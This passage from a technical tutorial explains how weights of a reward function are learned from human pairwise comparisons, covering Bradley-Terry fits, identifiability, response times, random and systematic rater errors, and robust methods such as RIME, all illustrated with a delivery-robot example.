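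A linear program, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, can find a surviving set of weights even with many objectives. For each answer, it requires the chosen run's utility to be higher by at least a small margin. Without the margin, weights of zero would satisfy every condition. The weights also need an upper limit, since multiplying a solution by 10 gives another solution. The method may return any surviving vector within these limits, and the constraints don't favor a ratio of 2 over one of 1.4.

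A single mistaken answer can rule out every set of weights. Suppose the owner correctly says "B over A" and "C over B", then mistakenly says "A over C". The weights would have to make B better than A, C better than B and A better than C. But the three score differences, φ(B) − φ(A), φ(C) − φ(B) and φ(A) − φ(C), add up to zero, so the three utility gaps also add up to zero and cannot all be positive.

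An owner who follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 would choose in a circle among A, B and C, in one direction or the other, in about 17% of such sets of three answers. Even asking the same question twice leaves no surviving weights if the owner gives different answers.

A mistake that causes no contradiction can do more damage. If the owner says "B over A" and then wrongly says "B over C", many weights still fit both answers, but (1, 2) does not, and later correct answers cannot restore it. In the Bayesian version, the same mistake would only lower the probability of (1, 2). Some programs allow each condition to be violated by some amount and minimise the total violation, which gives up the strict half-spaces but always returns a result.

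### Both methods on simulated answers

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted weights for their lockdown, insulin and highway tasks with both logistic regression and a linear program. Instances of the language model Gemini 3, prompted to act as a stakeholder and a facilitator, produced a small set of features for each task. Each question compared two imagined trajectories, each a list of feature totals drawn at random from plausible ranges. Logistic regression needs only the score differences, so nobody had to run a simulator to create the questions. The two lists differed in at most two features, to make them easier to compare.

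The researchers used logistic regression without a penalty to fit the weights to 2,000 answers from a simulated person who followed the Bradley-Terry model. They scaled the true reward so that this person would prefer the better trajectory with 90% probability on average. With that much inconsistency in so many answers, separation is unlikely, so the likelihood should have had a maximum at finite weights. They also restarted the optimiser from five random points, which should be unnecessary because the log-likelihood is concave.

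The linear program received 1,000 answers without any errors. It used a margin of 0.0001 and kept each weight between −1 and 1.

To judge the results, the researchers ranked 500 real trajectories by the learned reward and again by the true reward. The score is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0.9 means about 95% of pairs are in the same order. The table compares the weights from logistic regression with reward functions that a language model wrote from a very detailed description of the goal. Each figure is an average of three runs.

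| Task and goal | Weights from 2,000 noisy answers | Reward written by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown: few critical cases, light and stable restrictions | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Insulin: low health risk | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Insulin: low treatment cost and risk of death | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Highway: high average speed | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Comparisons gave much better results for two of these goals, and the written reward gave better results for the other two. High average speed is easy to write as a formula, so learning it from 2,000 answers has little benefit.

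On the highway goal, the linear program also scored 0.90, with a standard error of 0.09 for both methods. This doesn't show that the methods are equally good, because each received answers that matched its own assumptions. The linear program was never tested on the simulated person's noisy answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that error-free preferences may be a reasonable assumption when a language model answers the questions. But they also took a majority vote of three responses for each pair, which is useful only if the model's answers to the same pair can differ.

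The scores depended heavily on the quality of the features. When the program used the raw simulator variables for insulin dosing instead of the designed features, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for health risk and from 0.71 to 0.07 for treatment cost. The test may also have somewhat inflated the scores, because the researchers built the simulated person by fitting a substitute reward to the same 500 trajectories they later used to judge the learned weights. They used a substitute because the true reward could not score imagined trajectories directly.

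## What can comparisons reveal about the weights, and what can they not?

More answers from the owner shrink the standard errors, but no number of answers can reveal some facts about the weights. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the exact probabilities of all possible answers would determine its value. For the delivery robot, the ratio between the two weights is identifiable, but their overall size is not.

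### Strong preferences or consistent answers?

In the formula σ(βw·Δ), β and w appear only as a product. An owner with weights (1, 2) and β = 2 has a 12% chance of choosing A over B, and so does an owner with weights (2, 4) and β = 1. Their probabilities match on every other question too, so forced choices can't distinguish them. The program can learn the product βw, which is (2, 4) for both. This gives the sign of each weight and their ratio, but not how much the owner cares about either objective in absolute terms.

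The scale of the weights seldom matters for a robot with one owner, because (1, 2) and (2, 4) rank all runs in the same order. But it matters when a program adds up the weights of several people. If one resident's estimate is (1, 2) and another's is (0.5, 1), the second resident may care half as much, or may have answered less carefully.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner who has to add up people's costs in this way, for example when households shift their electricity use. The main analysis assumes that β is known, and an appendix outlines how to estimate it by having people choose between two options with the same allocation but different payments. In the robot example, the owner would choose between two copies of one run, one of which comes with a euro. If the owner takes the euro 88%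 of the time, β is 2 per euro, and dividing the product (2, 4) by 2 gives weights of 1 and 2 euros per unit.

This works because it sets the value of a euro to 1, so two residents' weights are comparable only if a euro is worth the same to both. The question is also unrealistic, since few people would turn down a free euro 12% of the time. Landolt and colleagues use identical allocations to simplify the analysis and note that any pair would work in principle. Attaching payments to different runs would probably give a more realistic β.

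### The sum-to-one mistake

Because their overall size is arbitrary, the weights can safely be rescaled to sum to one after the fit, so that (1, 2) becomes (0.33, 0.67). Requiring this during the fit while also holding β at 1 is a mistake, because the two restrictions together fix the scale of the product βw, which should be estimated from the answers.

The table shows three fits to the earlier tallies, in which the owner chose A over B 27 times in 100 and E over F 73 times in 100.

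| Fit | Weights (speed, clearance) | β | Predicted A over B | Predicted E over F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights free, β fixed at 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Weights sum to one, β free | (0.33, 0.67) | 3 | 27% | 73% |
| Weights sum to one, β fixed at 1 | (0.11, 0.89) | 1 | 25% | 69% |

In the last fit, the correct weights (0.33, 0.67) would make the gap between A and B only −0.33, which predicts that the owner chooses A 42% of the time. Matching the answers requires larger gaps. Because the sum of the weights is fixed, the program can produce larger gaps only by moving weight from speed to clearance, which gives a clearance-to-speed ratio of about 8 instead of 2. More answers would not correct this. A planner with these weights would choose B over C, although the owner prefers C.

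The error goes the other way for a less consistent owner. With a true β of 0.2, the answers about A and B alone would give a ratio of 1.7.

### Covering every direction

Even the ratios are identifiable only if the questions are varied enough. Two sets of weights give the same answer probabilities whenever they give the same utility gap for every pair the owner sees. To rule this out, the score differences must span the space of objectives, meaning that there are as many linearly independent differences as objectives. Ten objectives, for example, need at least ten pairs. Landolt and colleagues assume that the differences between possible allocations meet this condition, but the questions the program actually asks must meet it too.

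Suppose the owner also cares about energy use, with weights of 1.5 for speed, 2 for clearance and −0.25 for energy. If every extra unit of speed uses 2 more units of energy, one more unit of speed changes the utility by 1.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1. We can learn only this total from the answers, not the separate weights for speed and energy, so weights of (1, 2, 0) or (3, 2, −1) would predict every answer equally well. Adding a small penalty on large weights would favour a speed weight of 0.2 and an energy weight of 0.4, which gives energy use the wrong sign.

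The ambiguity is harmless as long as the relationship between speed and energy stays the same. But suppose a new motor uses only 1 unit of energy per unit of speed. B still scores 0.5 higher than A under the owner's true weights, but A now scores 1 higher than B under the weights (3, 2, −1). To separate the two objectives, the program needs pairs that break this relationship, such as two equally fast runs with different loads.

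When objectives are only partly linked, their weights are identifiable but hard to estimate. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that correlations between objectives complicated learning in a simulated route-choice task based on Shanghai's road network.

Anything that adds the same amount to every run's score also cancels out when runs are compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the learned scores are unique only up to a constant. Comparisons between runs therefore can't show whether the owner would rather keep the robot at home, unless staying at home is one of the options.

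### Changing the units

The ratio of 2 depends on the units of both objectives. If clearance is measured on the ten times finer scale from earlier, the owner's weights are (1, 0.2) instead of (1, 2). When the weights are scaled to sum to one, clearance's weight is one sixth instead of two thirds.

A ratio of weights is therefore best read as an exchange rate. If speed is measured in metres per second and clearance in metres, one more metre of clearance makes up for a loss of 2 metres per second. To see how much each objective matters in a particular choice, we can multiply its weight by its score difference. Between A and B, speed contributes 2 in favour of A and clearance contributes 3 in favour of B, and changing the units doesn't change these contributions.

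Units can also affect the fit. A penalty on squared weights shrinks a clearance weight of 2 much more than one of 0.2, even when both express the same owner's preference in different units. Dividing each score by its standard deviation across the runs penalizes the weights more evenly, but the planner must then apply the same scaling to new runs.

### Runs of different lengths

Adding a constant to the reward at every time step changes the predicted choice probabilities only if the two runs differ in length, because otherwise it cancels. Suppose A takes 20 steps and B takes 30, and the reward includes an extra 0.1 per step. A gains 2 and B gains 3, so the utility gap goes from −1 to −2 and the predicted chance of choosing A falls from 27% to 12%. With −0.1 per step, the gap would be zero. The constant acts as the weight on an additional objective, the number of steps.

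If the owner only compares clips of equal length, their answers cannot determine the value of a constant reward per time step, because positive and negative constants fit those answers equally well. This is a problem when the robot can decide how long a run lasts, since a positive constant rewards it for prolonging the run and a negative one rewards it for finishing early.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what unlimited noisy comparisons reveal when β is known. If a person compares fragments of any length, including a single step against no step at all, the answers determine the reward of every step that can occur. If the person compares only whole runs from the usual starting states, some ambiguity remains, known as potential shaping:

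1. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with the same value k for all starting states.
2. For each move from s to s′, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less.
3. Over a whole run, each potential that one step adds cancels against the next step, and only −k remains. Every run's total changes by the same amount, so the answers stay the same.

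If the potential is k in every state, the reward changes by the same amount, −(1 − γ)k, at every step. Comparisons cannot reveal this change here because the runs in this analysis never end. When a run can reach a final state, the potential there has to be zero, so the potential cannot be a nonzero constant.

### What inconsistent answers add

An owner who sometimes picks the worse run can reveal more about the weights than one who never does. Suppose the program records only the majority answer to each of the two repeated questions. Like the error-free answers earlier, these majorities show only that the clearance weight is more than 1.33 times the speed weight. The ratio could be 1.4 or 50, and the speed weight could be negative. With β = 1, however, the frequencies of the answers imply gaps of −1 and 1, and only the weights (1, 2) produce both.

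Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the runs, while the frequencies of choices in noisy comparisons also reveal the sizes of the gaps between them. When outcomes are uncertain, the order does not always determine which route is better. Suppose one route gives run C if the pavement is clear and run A if it is crowded, with equal chances, and another route always gives B. An owner who ranks C first, B second and A last could have any ratio between 1.33 and 3. The route that always gives B is better at a ratio of 2, by 6 to 5.75, but the uncertain route is better at a ratio of 1.5.

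More questions can partly make up for the lack of noise when utility is a weighted sum. If a perfectly consistent owner refuses to give up one unit of clearance for 1.9 units of speed but accepts 2.1, the ratio of the clearance weight to the speed weight must be between 1.9 and 2.1. But the program has to find questions this close to the owner's point of indifference.

The extra precision from frequencies depends entirely on the assumed link between the gap and the split. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies on the exact form of the noise and would not hold for many other kinds. The ratio of 2 would stay the same under Thurstone's normal noise, because equal splits would still mean equal gaps. But it changes under a version of He and Natenzon's rule, in which the split depends on the gap divided by the distance between the two runs' scores. A and B are 2.5 apart, and E and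 F are 1.41 apart, so equal splits now mean that the gap between A and B is 1.77 times as large as the gap between E and F. The weights that fit are −1.15 for speed for every 1 for clearance, which would mean that the owner dislikes speed. The conclusion from the majorities holds under both rules.

When the splits are unequal, the shape of the curve also matters. Suppose the owner answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and the program does not allow for this. It asks about A and B, and about two equally fast runs that differ by 2 units of clearance. Even with unlimited answers, it would estimate a ratio of 2.4. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the Bradley-Terry form is wrong, the fit approaches the closest model of that form, counting each pair according to how often it appears in the data. Asking the same person a different mix of questions could therefore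 produce different weights.

### How much one answer tells

Fisher information measures how sharply an answer is expected to narrow down the weights. For one forced choice with a known β, it is

β²p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ

where p is the probability of choosing the first run. This is the curvature of the log-likelihood with its sign reversed. It has three parts:

- **p(1 − p)** measures how uncertain the answer is. It is 0.25 for a coin flip, 0.20 for A against B, and 0.0025 for a utility gap of 6 with β = 1. An answer that the program could have predicted adds little.
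- **ΔΔᵀ** is the table of products of the score differences. For A and B, its rows are (4, −3) and (−3, 2.25). Larger differences give more information if p stays the same. The answer gives no information about changes that leave the gap as it is, such as adding (1.5, 2) to the weights.
- **β²** makes a consistent owner's answers more informative when the runs are close. On easy questions, a higher β brings p so close to 0 or 1 that the information falls.

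Adding up the information from all the answers and inverting the resulting table gives the approximate variances of the estimates. With 100 answers to each of the two earlier questions, the standard errors are 0.8 for speed and 1.0 for clearance. The errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.99, so the program tends to overestimate or underestimate both weights together. Replacing the question about E and F with one about B and C would reduce the standard errors to 0.26 and 0.43 with the same number of answers, because the two questions would then involve less similar tradeoffs.

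### Response times

The time an owner takes to answer offers another clue to the strength of a preference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model for this. Evidence starts at zero and drifts at a rate equal to the utility gap u, with random fluctuations along the way. The owner chooses A when the evidence reaches a boundary a, and B when it reaches −a. A cautious owner has a higher boundary, so the answers are slower but more consistent. The model gives:

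- probability of choosing A = σ(2au)
- mean decision time = (a/u) × tanh(au), or a² if u is zero

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The choice probability follows the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 2a. If we count A as 1 and B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is u/a. Choices alone give 2au, and multiplying this by u/a gives 2u², which does not depend on the boundary a.

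For example, an owner with weights (1, 2) and a boundary of 0.5 chooses A over B 27% of the time, and so does an owner with weights (2, 4) and a boundary of 0.25. But the owner with the larger weights answers four times as fast on average. Response times therefore separate strong preferences from caution, but not from noisy perception. The model sets the size of the random fluctuations to 1, and doubling the weights, the boundary and the fluctuations together would leave the choices and times unchanged.

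Li and colleagues estimate w/a by linear regression, which is enough to rank the options. To test the method, they fitted the diffusion model to each participant in three published datasets and simulated that person's answers. Given the same total answering time, a program that used response times identified the best option more reliably than one that used only choices. The answers were simulated from the same model the program was based on, so the test does not show how well that model describes real people.

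Response times help most on easy questions. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) derives the variance of the estimated weights with and without response times, treating the boundary as known. By its formulas, response times would lower the variance by only 15% if the question about A and B were repeated. For a question with a utility gap of 6 and β = 1, they would lower it by a factor of about 34. The owner almost always gives the same answer to such a question, but the speed of the answer still shows how strong the preference is.

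Later, *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) introduced a method that also works with other models of decision making. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate the average weights of a group of anonymous people with different tastes, even if each person answers only once. The paper proves that choices alone cannot identify this average when the boundary is unknown, but that response times can if everyone has the same boundary.

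They tested this on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Their method scored about 0.998 on a measure where 1 means the estimated weights point in exactly the right direction, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. Both scores are close to perfect. The measure ignores the overall size of the weights, so the test does not check whether response times recover that size.

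Real response times can also be too noisy to help. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained models to treat faster answers as signs of stronger preferences. With simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as the standard Bradley-Terry fit. It performed poorly with the recorded times of crowdworkers comparing language models' responses, even though it compared times only within each worker's answers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the workers' other tasks, such as writing justifications, may have obscured the link between speed and preference. Similarly, an owner comparing robot recordings needs time to watch them, so a long clip could make a preference look weak unless the program subtracts the viewing time.

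## How is random inconsistency handled?

### Answers that form a cycle

Contradictory answers are normal under the Bradley-Terry model. For the robot's owner, runs A, B and D have utilities of 5, 6 and 7, so B is better than A by 1 and D is better than B by 1. If the program asks about each pair once, the answers can form a cycle in two ways:

- B over A, D over B, A over D: 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119 = 0.064
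- A over B, B over D, D over A: 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881 = 0.064

The chance of a cycle in a set of three questions is about 13%, compared with 25% for an owner who answers at random. Over 20 such sets, the chance of at least one cycle is 93%. A single cycle therefore doesn't prove that the owner lacks coherent preferences.

The two directions of a cycle are equally likely under any weights. Dividing the probability of one direction by that of the other gives e raised to β times the sum of the three utility gaps around the cycle. The gaps add up to zero, so the ratio is 1, and the direction gives no information about the weights. But the occurrence of a cycle is evidence for small gaps, because larger gaps make cycles less likely. The weights (2, 4), for example, double every gap and give each direction a probability of only 0.014.

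Unlike the half-space method, logistic regression still gives a result when the answers form a cycle. If the cycle is the only data, the answers' effects on the weights cancel out and the best fit is (0, 0), which describes an owner who chooses at random. When there are many other answers, a cycle pulls the weights slightly towards zero.

Because the model makes cycles equally likely in either direction, an uneven split can also be used to test for real intransitivity, meaning a stable preference for B over A, D over B and A over D. Suppose the owner answers all three questions in 100 separate rounds. The model predicts about 13 cycles, each equally likely to run in either direction. Under the model, the chance that at least 12 of 13 cycles run the same way is about 0.3%. An owner who chose B over A 73% of the time, D over B 73% and A over D 60% would produce about 35 cycles, 32 of them in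 one direction.

The test depends little on the exact shape of the noise. Thurstone's model, or an owner who answers 10% of questions at random, would shift the split only to about 52/48. Memory is a bigger problem, because an owner who recalls earlier answers will repeat the same cycle in every round. The program should spread the rounds out and mix in other questions.

### Close calls and lapses

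Under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes cluster on close pairs. People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with difficulty, such as clicking the wrong button or looking away. A common way to allow for these lapses is to assume that the person answers at random with probability ε and follows the Bradley-Terry model otherwise:

P(A chosen) = (1 − ε)σ(βu) + ε/2

Half of the random answers are right by chance, so a lapse rate of 10% has the same effect as flipping 5% of the answers. The table compares this model, which Christiano and colleagues assumed, with the plain model for β = 1. The last two columns show how strongly one wrong answer pushes the weights, as a multiple of the score difference.

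| Utility gap | Wrong answers, ε = 0 | Wrong answers, ε = 0.1 | Push, ε = 0 | Push, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 6.6% | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 1.00 | 0.006 |

When two trajectories' scores differ by 8, the loss from one wrong answer (the negative logarithm of its probability) is about 8 if the model leaves out lapses and about 3 if it includes them. With lapses included, the answer has almost no effect on the weights, because it is more than 99% likely to be a lapse.

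Suppose the owner has compared A with B and B with C 100 times each, choosing A over B 27 times and B over C 38 times. The plain fit gives weights of (0.99, 1.98). The program then shows run G, which scores (4, 3.5), and run H, which scores (1, 1). G is better on both objectives and leads by 8 in utility, but the owner clicks on H by accident. That single answer changes the plain fit to (0.53, 1.24). With ε = 0.1, the fit is (1.11, 2.23) with or without the accident. These weights are slightly too large because the program now counts some ordinary mistakes as lapses, but their ratio is still 2.

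Lapses make the fit harder to compute. The log-likelihood is no longer concave, so it can have several peaks, and the optimizer should be run from several starting points. The lapse rate must also be estimated. Answers about A and B alone aren't enough, since β = 1 with 10% lapses gives the same split as β = 0.89 with none. Answers about an obvious pair, such as G and H, can distinguish the two cases. The first owner would get this pair wrong once in 20 answers and the second about once in 1,200. But questions this easy reveal little about the weights.

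### Simulated teachers with faults

Researchers often test learning methods on simulated people, because they can then compare the result with the true reward. Early tests mostly used simulated people who never made mistakes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced a benchmark with more realistic "teachers", each of which compares two short clips of an agent. Apart from an error-free teacher called Oracle, there are five, and each has one fault or habit:

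- **Stochastic** follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1.
- **Mistake** always knows the better clip but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time, which corresponds to ε = 0.2.
- **Myopic** gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the start of a 50-step clip counts for less than 1% of the end.
- **Skip** refuses to answer if both clips have a total reward below a threshold.
- **Equal** calls the clips equally good if their totals differ by less than a threshold.

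The thresholds rise as the agent improves. The four tasks were making a two-legged figure walk, making a four-legged figure walk, pressing a button with a robot arm, and sweeping an object into a hole with a robot arm. Lee and colleagues tested PrefPPO, a version of Christiano and colleagues' method, and PEBBLE. PEBBLE first lets the agent explore without any reward, and it updates the rewards of old experience whenever it learns from new answers. It did better than PrefPPO on most tasks. Both algorithms performed fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often poorly with Mistake and Stochastic.

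In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) later compared PEBBLE with their more robust method, also called RIME, using most of these teachers. The table shows five-run averages for the return on the two-legged walking task, where the maximum is 1,000, and the success rate on the button-pressing task.

| Teacher | Walking, PEBBLE | Walking, RIME | Button, PEBBLE | Button, RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
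| Oracle | 877 | 959 | 100% | 100% |
| Equal | 931 | 955 | 100% | 100% |
| Skip | 904 | 951 | 100% | 100% |
| Myopic | 763 | 952 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistake, 10% wrong | 749 | 909 | 93% | 100% |
| Mistake, 30% wrong | 431 | 741 | 22% | 80% |

With 10% wrong answers, PEBBLE lost only 15% and 7% of its performance on these two tasks, though Cheng and colleagues describe the effect as dramatic. Performance collapsed with 30% wrong answers, even though that teacher answered twice as many questions as the 10% teacher. On the four-legged task, PEBBLE's return fell from 620 with Oracle to 125 at 30%.

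These results don't show how much wrong answers would harm the robot owner's weights, because the algorithms learned a neural network instead of a weighted sum. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) treats the two as separate families of methods. A large network can fit individual wrong answers, while two weights can only average over them. If a faulty button flipped 10% of the owner's answers about A, B and C, unlimited answers would give weights of (0.79, 1.57), with almost the same ratio as (1, 2). The ratio barely changes because both questions are fairly close. Wrong answers distort it more when close and easy questions are mixed. For example, the accidental choice of H over G moved the ratio from 2 to about 2.3.

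### Filtering out wrong answers

Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces the answers 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05 during training. It brought only marginal gains with the Mistake teacher. Smoothing works differently from the lapse model, although the two look similar. After the accidental choice of H over G, smoothing would reduce the push on the weights only from 1.00 to 0.95, while the lapse model reduces it to 0.006.

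RIME filters the answers instead. Each time it updates the reward, it calculates the loss of every answer under the current reward and sorts the answers by two thresholds:

1. It keeps answers with a loss below the lower threshold, which changes during training.
2. It reverses answers with a loss above 6.9, meaning that the current reward gives them a probability below 1 in 1,000.
3. It ignores the rest.

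RIME would reverse the choice of H over G, which has a loss of 8, and count it as a choice of G. This is useful if the current reward is roughly right, but if it is wrong, the filter discards correct answers and the reward gets worse. RIME therefore pretrains the reward network, before the first question, to predict the bonus the agent receives for exploring. With 30% wrong answers on the button task, the full method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 65% without pretraining and 51% without reversing answers.

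More answers still help when filtering is used. At the same error rate, RIME's return on the walking task rose from 493 with 500 answers to 741 with 1,000.

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts. With 100 answers, RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. This is encouraging, but the test was small, and the students may sometimes have disagreed with the experts about what makes a good backflip.

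### Estimating choice consistency

RIME judges answers one at a time. A program can also estimate β, which measures how consistent the person is overall. One way is to repeat questions. As calculated earlier, a 73/27 split produces the same answer twice 61% of the time, so an agreement rate of 61% on A and B implies that β times the utility gap is 1. To get β itself, the program has to fix the length of the weight vector. If it sets that length to 1, β is the length of the weight vector from the unrestricted fit, which is 2.2 for (0.99, 1.98).

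Repeated questions also show whether the inconsistency is random. Suppose the fitted weights predict that the owner will repeat an answer 61% of the time, but the owner repeats it 95% of the time. The answers that don't fit the weights are too stable to be noise, and a missing objective or a systematic bias is more likely. This check, too, works only if the owner doesn't remember the earlier answers.

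Another way to estimate β is to ask calibration questions, for which the program already knows the utility gaps. It might ask the owner to suppose that speed is worth 1 point per unit and clearance 2, and then ask which of two runs scores more. It then chooses the β that makes the answers most probable. With a β of 1, the owner picks the better run in 73% of pairs with a gap of 1, and with a β of 0.5, in 62%. After 20 such answers, the standard error of the estimate is still about 0.5. People may also be more or less careful when applying someone else's weights than when following their own taste.

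Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether calibrating β improves reward learning. Simulated people guided an agent across a grid of coloured cells by giving demonstrations, comparing pairs of routes or stopping the agent partway. The reward was a weighted sum of colour features. The program estimated β from 20 calibration answers, then inferred the reward from five new ones. When the people were very inconsistent, estimating β worked much better than assuming β = 1 and almost as well as knowing the true β. It also helped with some systematic biases, but not with excessive optimism.

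Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the only candidate weights are (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the owner picks A over B by mistake. This answer favours the wrong weights by a factor of 3.4 if the assumed β is 1, about 150 if it is 5, and only 1.4 if it is 0.2. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when no good estimate is available.

They also give a proof that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the best fits for any assumed β. But the proof assumes that the probability of a choice depends only on the chosen option, and the claim doesn't hold for comparisons in general. In the earlier table of candidates, two correct answers left (−1, 2) ahead of (1, 2). Guessing too low a β can also distort the fit even when there are many answers. The sum-to-one fit assumed β = 1 when the right value was 3, and unlimited answers gave a ratio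 of 8 instead of 2.

The evidence from real people is limited. Seven users gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards that the researchers had specified. The researchers made the demonstrations difficult with slippery controls, and estimating β improved the rewards learned from them. It made little difference for comparisons, because the users answered them almost perfectly. Estimating β helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request, since it could then avoid the unreliable kind.

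### People who differ in reliability

If several residents share the same weights, the program can estimate a separate β for each and set the first resident's β to 1 to fix the scale. Separate fits of (1, 2) and (0.5, 1) would then mean that the second resident is half as consistent as the first.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali et al., 2026) allows this parameter to be negative. The method learns a trust value α for each expert and a single reward shared by all of them, and the probability of choosing A becomes σ(αu). A positive α means the expert's answers agree with the reward, and a value near zero means they are random. A negative α means they are reversed, perhaps because a resident thought the task was to click on the worse run. Reversed answers are as informative as correct ones once they are flipped.

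The answers depend only on the product of α and the utility gap. Suppose three residents answer normally and one answers in reverse. The weights (1, 2) with trust values of 1, 1, 1 and −1 fit exactly as well as the weights (−1, −2) with −1, −1, −1 and 1. Under the second solution, the robot would drive slowly and close to pedestrians, and no number of answers could rule it out.

Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable experts outnumber reversed ones. The program starts with a reward of zero and equal trust in everyone, so the first step is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The reversed resident cancels out one of the other three, and the remaining two determine the direction. Trust then rises for residents who agree with the estimated reward and falls for the one who doesn't.

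The test used simulated experts, with 200 runs for each mix. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction, compared with a version that started from a large random reward.

| Experts | Start from zero | Start from a large random reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

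With ten experts, starting from zero succeeded in about 99% of runs whenever reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones. Experts who reversed only some of their answers got a trust value near zero or slightly above it, so their answers had little effect.

The method also improved the behaviour of trained agents. With three reliable experts and one reversed expert, the robot arm succeeded at the sweeping task about 85% of the time using the method, about half as often using RIME, and almost never using PEBBLE. The gap narrowed when the fourth expert answered at random. RIME did worse with the reversed expert because it is designed to detect individual wrong answers and doesn't take into account who gave them. On the walking task, with two reliable and two random experts, the return after 500 answers was 533 when a fifth expert was reversed and 263 when the fifth was random. The difference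 had disappeared by 3,000 answers.

These simulated experts all judged by the same true reward, so the tests don't cover people with different tastes. A resident who cares only about speed would usually choose A over B, and the method could wrongly treat this as unreliability. Fitting each resident separately would help distinguish the two cases. Apart from estimation error, residents who differ only in reliability have weights that are positive or negative multiples of each other, such as (1, 2), (0.5, 1) and (−1, −2), whereas the speed-minded resident's weights would be (1, 0). For the delivery robot, an engineer who knows that everyone prefers more clearance can also settle the sign without a majority by requiring the clearance weight to be positive.

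## What happens to the weights when people err systematically?

Random mistakes shift the weights in both directions, so their effect averages out as the answers accumulate. A systematic error, or bias, changes the answer probabilities, so collecting more answers only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong probabilities.

Suppose the owner judges each recording mainly by its end, counting the first half a quarter as much as the second. The robot first drives along empty pavement and then passes the pedestrians, so the runs differ in speed only in the first half and in clearance only in the second. An owner whose true weights for speed and clearance are (1, 2) therefore answers like someone with weights (0.25, 2). After 100 answers about A and B and 100 about B and C, the standard error of the speed weight is about 0.3. After 10,000 of each, it is 0.03, and the estimate is almost certainly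 close to the wrong value, 0.25. A planner with the learned weights would choose B over C, although the owner prefers C.

The harm this does depends on the recordings. If both halves of the clip contributed equally to every score difference, both weights would shrink by the same factor and their ratio would stay at 2. With varied recordings, the program could also score the halves separately, and would find weights of (0.25, 0.5) for the first and (1, 2) for the second. But the answers can't show whether the owner forgets the beginning or cares less about it.

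### Differences that are hard to see

People also miss things. An even split of answers may mean that two runs are about equally good, or that they differ in a way few viewers notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates the two cases with this model:

log-odds of choosing the first run = default + attention × utility gap

Attention plays the same role as β, but it can differ from pair to pair. The default is a bias towards one option that is unrelated to its utility, such as a habit of picking whichever run comes first. The model draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort. The harder a pair is to inspect, the lower the attention. Xing presents the formula as an assumption motivated by the theory and does not fully derive it.

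Xing's example has three items, A, B and C, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0. To keep them apart from the robot's earlier runs, call them X, Y and Z. Let Z be a baseline run with both scores set to 0. Y is one unit faster, and X has one more unit of clearance, so weights of (1, 2) give the right utilities. Viewers notice speed easily and clearance hardly at all. There are no defaults, and for a small positive number ε the log-odds are:

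- X over Y: ε
- X over Z: ε
- Y over Z: 5ε

All three majorities favour the better run. The Bradley-Terry fit sets the utilities so that each run's predicted number of wins matches the observed number. Near an even split, a probability is roughly 1/2 plus a quarter of the log-odds, so each run's fitted log-odds must add up to its observed ones. If the program asks about each pair equally often and fixes Z's utility at 0, the utilities x and y follow in three steps:

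1. For X, (x − y) + x = ε + ε, so 2x − y = 2ε.
2. For Y, (y − x) + y = −ε + 5ε, so 2y − x = 4ε.
3. Solving both gives x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3.

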